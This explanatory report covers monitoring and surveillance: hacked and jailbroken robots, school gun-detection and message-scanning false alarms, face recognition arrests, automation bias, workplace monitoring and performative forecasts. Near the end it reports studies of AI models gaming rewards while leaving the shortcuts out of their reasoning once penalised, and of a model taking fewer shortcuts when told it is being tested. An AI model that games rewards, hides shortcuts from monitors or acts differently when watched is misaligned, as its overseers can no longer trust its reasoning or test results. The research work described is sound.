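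Some larger robots have serious flaws too. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a research version of Unitree's G1 from Bluetooth range without a password. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported in August that nobody had confirmed which software versions fixed the problem. Posch's *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (2026) covers an investigation in which Benn Jordan also found a way to run arbitrary commands on one of the company's four-legged robots.

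Robots controlled by language models can also be jailbroken, which means that someone finds wording that gets the model to ignore its safety rules. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, cites experiments in which researchers used jailbreaks to make a wheeled robot and a Unitree robot dog behave harmfully. If a robot is observe-only just because its instructions say so, a successful jailbreak may remove that limit. A speed limit built into the motor controller would still apply, provided the model cannot change it.

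Gong and colleagues find that earlier reviews focused more on attacks and defences than on privacy. Most of the evidence on hijacking comes from researchers testing robots, and few attacks on the public have been confirmed. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small. The risk is greater where a robot watches people someone has reason to target, such as hospital patients or residents of a women's refuge.

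### Whether a robot's presence changes people's choices

Knightscope advertises "mobile physical deterrence" as a benefit of the K5, so its customers buy the robot partly to influence people who see it. Any visible camera may have a similar effect. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of a robot's physical body by comparing robots with screens, speakers and virtual characters.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026) summarises experiments on how people respond to physical robots. A review of 65 studies found that people viewed a physical robot more favourably than a virtual version, and sometimes did better at tasks with it. In healthcare, participants trusted a robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions. Other studies found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart or a smart speaker, but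 in the smart-speaker study, people were more willing to keep using the robot after it failed. That could be a problem with a monitoring robot, because users might keep relying on it after it had missed something.

In a 2017 experiment at Harvard University, researchers placed a wheeled robot outside a locked student residence and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried food and posed as a delivery machine, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. The samples were small and all from one campus, but the result suggests that a robot with a believable job could enter places its operator has no right to observe.

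These findings apply only partly to patrol robots, because the robots in the experiments mostly spoke to people, taught them or asked them for something. A silent robot that drives past may have much less influence.

### Robots and fixed cameras

We can separate the effects of a robot's body from those of its sensors by imagining it bolted to the floor with everything else running. It could no longer run into a child or drive in front of a bus, though it could still be in the way. It would still record everyone who passed, and a stranger with stolen access could still watch and listen. A wall-mounted camera with a microphone and a speaker poses the same privacy risks in the area it covers.

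| Harm | Fixed camera | Mobile robot | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Only if it falls | Can hit people or make drivers brake | Mass and movement |
| Obstruction | Rare on a wall or ceiling | Can block a pavement or doorway | Physical size |
| Recording of bystanders | Covers one area | Covers every place on its route | Sensing, extended by movement |
| Exposure of a home's layout | Shows part of a room | Can supply a plan of the whole floor | Sensing and movement together |
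| Takeover by a stranger | Can watch, and speak if there is a speaker | Can also change rooms or follow someone | Network access, made worse by movement |
| Undue trust or compliance | Little reason to expect it | Found in some experiments but not others | Physical presence |

Perlo and colleagues argue that robots can monitor people's behaviour well beyond the limits of immobile cameras and microphones. Movement also makes recording harder to avoid. A tenant who knows that a camera covers the front door can use the back door, but a robot may be at either. However, cameras in every corridor of a building may record more than a single robot, which can only be in one place at a time.

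Some privacy measures can make collisions more likely. Covering a ceiling camera only stops the recording, but covering the camera a robot vacuum uses to avoid obstacles may make it run into things. The K5's data sheet lists laser and sonar sensors for navigation separately from the cameras. A robot with that design might be able to patrol without storing any video, although its operator would lose the evidence that most customers want. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, but the robot then takes twice as long to get out of the way in a narrow corridor.

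## Monitoring systems whose alarms people act on

If software searches a security camera's pictures for guns, a false alarm can bring armed police, even though the camera itself is fixed to a wall and cannot physically hurt anyone.

### From sensor to response

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells gun-detection software to schools. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes how an alert travels:

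1. The school's existing security cameras supply the pictures.
2. The software looks for objects that resemble firearms and scores how likely each one is to be a threat.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the alert.
4. The staff pass some alerts on to the school's security personnel.
5. School officials decide whether to involve the police.

The software cannot detain anyone, but the people who respond to its alarms can, so in practice it has whatever power they have.

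### Base rates and thresholds

The base rate is the proportion of real events among everything a monitor checks. If it is low, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in 10,000 is real, the monitor catches 95% of real events, and 1% of harmless events set it off. In a million events, 100 are real and 999,900 are harmless. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms are true.

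In general, if p is the base rate, s the proportion of real events that the monitor catches and f the proportion of harmless events that set it off, then

share of alarms that are true = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

An operator can cut the false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more real events. The second row of this table is the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible figures for the same million events.

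| Threshold | Real events caught | Real events missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Very high | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The best threshold depends on the response. Let q be the chance that a particular alarm is true, M the harm that responding to a real event prevents, and F the harm that responding to a false alarm causes. A response is worthwhile if

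q × M > (1 − q) × F.

If a guard only has to glance at a screen, missing a real threat might do 1,000 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, so it makes sense to check any alarm with more than about a 0.1% chance of being true. If the response is an armed search, a missed threat might be only 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the chance should be at least 5%. A school that sets its threshold for the guard's check and then sends police in response to the same alarms has set it far too low.

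Baltimore County, Maryland, has used Omnilert since 2023, and its results show how much filtering is needed when looking for a rare event. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would produce 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four calls. Some of the forwarded alerts that didn't require a call were still not software mistakes, because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

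### The Kenwood High School alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys. They found no weapon, and one officer explained, "It's the Omnilert."

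People had recognised the mistake before anyone called the local precinct, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

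The principal had not noticed the cancellation. A state inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. Anyone watching a video this way on a phone could miss a separate text message cancelling the alert. The school system says principals receive alerts only for awareness and its safety office decides whether to call the police. But the principal had a picture of a possible gunman and a way to reach the police, so the principal's mistake could override the office's decision.

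Ten of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the police, but the responding officers did not know that their own department's representative had helped cancel it. They were answering a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which is much more alarming than an unconfirmed computer alert.

*Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile, quotes Omnilert as saying that "the process functioned as intended". GovTech, a site covering technology in government, reported that the school superintendent likewise said the program "did what it was supposed to do". These statements fairly describe the first two minutes, when the software flagged an object and people checked it, but they are a poor defence of the whole system because the way it delivered its messages helped to cause the police response.

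The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the bag, and had shown no racial bias. Allen, who is Black, is now in therapy. His grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported a white student. The inspector general's finding covers only the software, not the principal's later decision to report Allen.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. Allen and his friends sued in November 2026, claiming that officials had introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). In the complaint, they also say the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, which, if true, means the score was a poor guide to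 whether the police should come.

### School message monitoring

Many American schools also use software that scans what students write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored students online, but notes that no current public figures show how common the practice is.

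Vendors rarely publish their false alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained records for the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which used a product called Gaggle. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

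When a danger is rare, it is a good result if a third of alerts are worth attention. But the Lawrence figures do not show how serious those alerts were or how many students in trouble went undetected. Officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Students sued the district over the monitoring in 2025, and a judge later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees for breaking the state's open records law, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

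The response can be severe even when the software correctly reports what a student wrote. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her by calling her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which made Gaggle's alerts more dangerous to students without any change to the software. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

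In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these examinations may have saved a child's life, but the count alone doesn't show how many were necessary. Officials who treat each examination as proof that the alert was correct risk circular reasoning, because the alert led to the examination.

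### Arrests after false face matches

Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces. A larger database is more likely to include the suspect, but it also contains more lookalikes. If a stranger's photo has a one in ten million chance of passing as a match, a search of a billion photos will return about 100 false matches, whether or not the suspect is in the database.

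Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* describes the July 2025 arrest of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother. Officers arrested her in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, but they may refile them.

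Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photo on a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a service with billions of pictures from the internet. They sent the result to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the thief. Even a perfect match would have identified only the face on the card, and the person holding a fake card need not be the person in its photo, as Fargo's police chief pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The chief has since banned the use of other police departments' face recognition. According to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), Lipps has sued, alleging that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest.

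A match can also seem more certain as people pass it on. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals made in Maryland while she was living in Oklahoma. A bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her. The investigator told two other counties that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, without mentioning the software. Officers in those counties could still have asked the first county how it had identified her.

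Yu and Wessler count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that police used the software. Their list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit over a 2024 arrest in Kentucky went forward in November 2026. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Nobody has published the total number of searches, so we can't calculate from these cases how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

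### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

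*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
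|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in hospitals, because a product that was wrong on 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan randomly divided 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, into two groups. Both groups received advice from a language model on six written cases. The group given correct advice throughout scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. The course evidently did not prevent automation bias, but without an untrained group for comparison, the trial could not show whether the course reduced it.

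*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chances of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

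### Alarm fatigue

When most alarms are false, people may start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment, students worked on a computer task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true. If the guards in the worked example did the same, they would answer about 1% of alarms. If they chose which to answer at random, they would catch about one of the 95 real events that the monitor had detected. This is an extrapolation, because the alarms in the experiment were true at least 25% of the time.

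In a 2015 study, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed nurses at work and reviewed more than 5,000 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, about 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. They might have been busier at those times, so the study does not prove that the alarms caused the delay.

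People who review images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who sees a real gun once in several hundred alerts may likewise dismiss it.

A monitor's record influences whether staff trust its alarms too readily (automation bias) or start to ignore them (alarm fatigue). Automation bias is more likely when the monitor is usually right, and alarm fatigue is more likely when it is usually wrong. Raising the alarm threshold may therefore reduce fatigue but make staff less critical of the alarms that remain.

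### When a monitor stays silent

A monitor can also do harm by giving no alarm, if people take its silence to mean that all is well. In a 1999 experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit, some had an automated aid that was meant to point out important events but missed six of them. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those six, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments, although both groups could see the same readings.

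Many hospital monitors are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment can save lives. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they studied, the alert would have gone off in 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

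The absence of an alert was only weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Across all the stays, 6.6% of patients had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of patients without an alert. A doctor who relaxed because no alert had appeared would have been relying on a difference of about one percentage point. The study did not test whether doctors did this.

Epic disputed the findings and later released a revised model that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. In 2024 another Michigan study found that the original model did no better than chance when researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered.

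Other sepsis monitors have done better. A 2022 study of a system called TREWS at five US hospitals found that patients' death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. A 2024 study found that the death rate among sepsis patients at two San Diego emergency departments fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospitals introduced a system called COMPOSER. Neither study assigned patients at random. Clinicians who responded quickly to TREWS may have given better care in other ways, and other changes in San Diego may have contributed to the fall.

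Omnilert also faces a lawsuit in which a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges that its software was running but failed to spot the gunman's pistol before the first shots. No court has yet ruled on the claim. If a camera cannot see a pistol under a jacket, the absence of an alert does not show that nobody is carrying one.

### Whether human review solves the problem

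People often argue that monitors are safe as long as a person checks each alarm before anyone acts. Regulators also rely on such checks, and one exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act depends on proper human review.

Review can greatly increase the share of alarms that are true. In the worked example, suppose a reviewer rejects 96% of the false alarms and approves 95% of the true ones. About 90 true alarms and 400 false ones remain, so the true share rises from 0.9% to 18%. Review also causes another five missed events and, at 30 seconds per alarm, takes 84 hours of the reviewer's time. But if the reviewer approves 95% of all alarms regardless of what they show, the true share stays at 0.9%, even though each approved alarm is recorded as confirmed by a person.

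The difference is whether the reviewer can find out something that the monitor did not use. A guard who walks over to a student can see a bag of crisps. A detective who compares the suspect's photo with the face the software selected learns little, because the software chose that face for its similarity. Witness line-ups have the same flaw. Yu and Wessler explain that witnesses will tend to pick a lookalike found by software if the other people in the line-up look less like the suspect. They attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

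Police could often have checked better evidence. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was visibly not pregnant. Lipps' bank records could have cleared her before the arrest. Police policies often state that a match is only a lead, and police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when they arrested Osorio. A stricter settlement in Detroit now bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up.

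Reviewers also need enough authority that other people follow their decisions. At Kenwood, the reviewers had time and training and correctly cancelled the alarm, but the cancellation did not stop the principal or the police. It would have been much harder to miss if the software had then blocked access to the original picture or displayed the cancellation across it.

Skills may also fade if people stop making judgements for themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a research review, found that few studies raised this problem and none had tracked it systematically over time.

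### Evidence of net benefit

Some monitoring does more good than harm. In a trial published in 2024, researchers switched on sepsis alerts in random order across 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The alerts used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial is stronger evidence for monitoring with a prompt response than for AI.

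A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, with almost no increase in false positives. Automation bias evidently did not cancel out the benefit, perhaps because the AI was right much more often than the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment.

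The evidence for school and police monitors is much weaker. Baltimore County's statement mentions cases in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes" but does not describe or count them. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that police forces are adopting AI so quickly that they have little to rely on except vendors' promises.

School shootings are too rare for one district, even one with 165 schools, to measure whether gun detection prevents them. Researchers could still measure how often the software detects a replica gun in a planned test, how long a warning takes to reach the right person, and how many students the police search by mistake. To test message monitoring, a district could introduce the software at randomly chosen schools first and compare self-harm, hospital admissions and arrests there with those at the schools still waiting for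 it.

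## How being watched changes people and AI models

A monitor can change what people do without raising an alarm, because people who know or suspect they are being watched expect consequences and adjust their behaviour. Suppose a delivery firm puts a camera in each van to detect drivers using their phones. Without ever triggering an alert, the camera may lead a driver to put the phone away, which makes the road safer, but also to skip a rest stop for fear of looking lazy.

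A simple model shows which behaviour is most likely to change. Let b be what an action is worth to someone, p the chance they think it has of getting them into trouble, and C how much that trouble would cost them. They will hold back if

p × C > b.

Suppose a curious person values reading an encyclopedia article at $1 but thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that reading it will put them on a government watchlist. If they would pay $200,000 to stay off the list, the expected cost of reading the article is $2, so they read something else. Someone planning a crime may value the article far more and read it anyway. Surveillance can therefore discourage harmless behaviour more easily than the behaviour it is meant to detect. Both the probability and the cost of being listed are the person's own guesses, so a mistaken fear deters them as much as a justified one.

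Researchers disagree about whether a picture of eyes is enough to make people behave as if someone were watching. In a 2006 experiment at Newcastle University, staff paid almost three times as much into an honesty box for drinks in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above it as in weeks with a picture of flowers. But a 2017 analysis pooling later experiments found that such pictures did not make people more generous overall.

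### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether the news changed what people read on Wikipedia by tracking monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related topics from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016).

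Views of the articles fell by nearly 30% after the NSA revelations. They fell further for topics that people in a separate survey had rated as especially privacy-sensitive, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow. Reading the articles was legal, and the NSA had not contacted the readers.

Penney could not assign some readers to hear the news and others to miss it, so something else might explain part of the fall. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations. A general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation, because groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same sudden drop. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, partly because public page counts at the time left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site, which more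 and more readers were using.

The study measured page views but not motives, and some readers may have found the same facts elsewhere. Reuters reported that Penney considered the study the most direct evidence so far that the NSA's practices had discouraged legal behaviour (Menn, 2016). Such evidence can matter in court, because people who sue over surveillance usually have to show that it has harmed them.

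### Monitoring at work

Employers often introduce monitoring because they expect it to make people work harder. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) tested this by combining earlier studies. It reports each effect as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
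|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberately slow work | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. This assumes that half of the workforce is monitored and that stress follows a bell curve. A slight rise in stress may still matter to a company with 100,000 employees, especially if monitoring doesn't lead them to do more work.

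Other analyses disagree about performance. Carroll (2006), which treated electronic monitoring as a way of giving workers feedback, found that more of it went with better performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no gain from monitoring that lacked an explicit purpose. Their 2022 version covered 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when it was open and less invasive, but it raised stress whatever form it took. The later analyses could draw on many more studies than Carroll's, so they are the better guide to the average effect.

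Monitoring can have large effects in particular workplaces even if its average effect is near zero. A 2015 study examined 392 American restaurants after their owners installed software that looked for signs of theft in waiters' transactions. Detected theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, an increase worth far more than the stolen money. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently, not from managers replacing them. The waiters may have put more effort into selling once stealing became riskier.

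Monitoring lowered output at a Chinese mobile phone factory. Workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but went back to the official methods when managers were looking, so the managers, who were watching in order to improve the work, saw only the slower methods. In an experiment published in 2012, a Harvard researcher had curtains put up around some production lines, and their output rose by 10–15%.

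The benefits of monitoring may not last. A 2017 study of 71 hospital units used electronic badges to record whether staff washed their hands when they should. Compliance rose substantially but began to decline after about two years. When the hospitals stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its original level. The staff may have come to see hand-washing as something they did because they were monitored.

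A similar loss of personal responsibility might explain why monitored employees break rules slightly more often. Companies may also choose to monitor workplaces that already have a problem, but an experiment with 200 American employees avoided this difficulty by telling half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance, then giving everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more. In related surveys, monitored employees felt less responsible for what they did, though the effect was weaker among those who thought their employer treated them fairly.

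People may resist monitoring by AI more than monitoring by a human supervisor. In 2024, researchers at Cornell University reported four experiments with almost 1,200 participants. In one, small groups brainstormed ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them, and both told them to come up with more ideas. More than 30% of participants criticised the AI monitoring, while about 7% criticised the human monitoring, and the groups monitored by AI produced fewer ideas. People objected less when the researchers presented the AI as a way to help them improve rather than to judge them.

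The Cornell experiments compared two kinds of monitor, so they do not show how either compares with no monitoring. They were also short. An employee who works under an AI monitor for years might get used to it, or come to resent it more after an unfair rating.

### Goodhart's law

Monitoring can also improve the numbers a manager sees without improving the work. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about the statistics central banks use to control the money supply, but the idea applies wherever people can raise a score without doing what it is supposed to represent.

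Suppose a call centre's software times every call, and the average call lasts eight minutes. In an eight-hour day, each employee takes 60 calls and solves 90% of the callers' problems, or 54. The company then starts paying a bonus for short calls, so employees hurry customers off the phone and the average falls to six minutes. Each employee now takes 80 calls a day but solves only 60% of the problems, or 48. The average call time has improved by a quarter, but employees solve fewer problems and many customers have to ring again.

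The software's timings are accurate throughout, but they were a fair guide to efficiency only while nobody had a reason to shorten a call except by solving the problem sooner. The company could also count solved problems, but if employees decide which problems to mark as solved, a bonus for that number may distort it too.

### A monitor that feeds an AI model's reward

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs that a model is getting a high score without doing the task properly. This monitoring changes the model if developers use the findings to reward or penalise it in training, but not if they only record them.

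Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like progress to anyone monitoring only that text. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

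If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, although it comes from only two runs.

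The result is an example of Goodhart's law, because the penalty made the monitor's reading a target. Training strengthens whatever earns a better score, and in this run the model scored better when it left shortcuts out of its reasoning. This required no awareness or fear of the monitor.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which one recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, took fewer shortcuts when its instructions mentioned that it was being tested. Good test results may therefore overstate how well such a model behaves in ordinary use.

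### When observation changes little

Observation has almost no effect on behaviour that has already happened. Penney's study used old page counts, so it could not have discouraged anyone from reading about car bombs in 2013. But people who learn that researchers or employers routinely go through old records may become more careful about what they do next.

People who know about a monitor may also ignore it if they are confident that nothing will happen to them. In the simple model above, p × C is then close to zero. For example, staff have little reason to change their routes if their office counts how many people enter each floor without identifying them. Their confidence depends on trust in the operator, and it may disappear if the office later connects the counter to staff badges.

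Behaviour may also stay the same because people already do what the observer wants, or because others are already watching. In a year-long trial that began in 2012 in Rialto, California, police officers used force about half as often on shifts when they wore body cameras. A much larger trial in Washington, D.C., which randomly assigned cameras to more than 2,000 officers, found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Perhaps the Washington officers were already used to bystanders filming them, or had less room to improve. Officers with and without cameras also worked together, which could have hidden a small effect.

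People can get used to a monitor they dislike. Researchers in Helsinki recorded life in ten volunteers' homes for six months with cameras and microphones, and logged what the residents did on their computers and phones. Many residents changed their habits at first, for example by avoiding the cameras' view when undressed, but most gradually got used to the recording. People who volunteer for such a study are probably more tolerant of monitoring than most. These volunteers also knew that the researchers had no interest in punishing them, an assurance that a visitor who discovers a robot vacuum's camera doesn't have.

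To keep a monitor from changing an AI model in training, developers mainly need to keep its readings out of the reward. Even then, the readings can accidentally influence which model they release. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest warnings, it may have picked either the version that takes the fewest shortcuts or the one that mentions them least.

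## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People react to forecasts as well as to monitors, and their reactions can change the event being forecast. A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called performative. If a traffic app predicts little traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, making the prediction wrong. If a video site predicts that a viewer will like a clip and displays it prominently, the viewer is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction come true. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023).

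*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a prediction of an illness's severity affects the patient's treatment, and therefore their chance of survival. Suppose a model gives an unconscious patient almost no chance of recovery, and the doctors withdraw life support. The patient dies, and the forecast appears correct in the hospital's records even if the patient would have recovered with treatment.

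People often want a forecast to change the outcome. Doctors may predict a disease to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, and a useful forecast may then look wrong. If a model predicts a 60% risk of a heart attack for each of 100 patients and treatment cuts the risk to 20%, about 20 of them will have one. In the records, the model will appear to have exaggerated the risk threefold. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says that accuracy can be "a paradoxical notion" in such cases.

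### A bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecasts of whether banks will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. A gloomy forecast frightens customers. Let q be the published forecast, as a number from 0 to 1, and suppose that

chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.8 × q.

If the forecast has no effect, the chance is 10%. But if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, the chance rises to 18%, so the forecast is too low. A forecast q is self-consistent if it is still right after people have read it, which here requires q = 0.1 + 0.8 × q. The only solution is q = 0.5, or 50%.

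A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 50% chance happen half the time, and likewise for every other percentage. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 50% for 100 such banks, about 50 will suffer a run, so the forecaster is calibrated. Without the forecasts there would have been about 10 runs. The about 40 extra runs don't show up as errors in the forecaster's record, because the record contains only what happened after publication. To detect the extra runs, the newspaper would have to withhold the forecasts for some randomly chosen banks and compare the results.

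Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that an influential economic forecast would always invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists as long as the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. On a square graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left side to the right side must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

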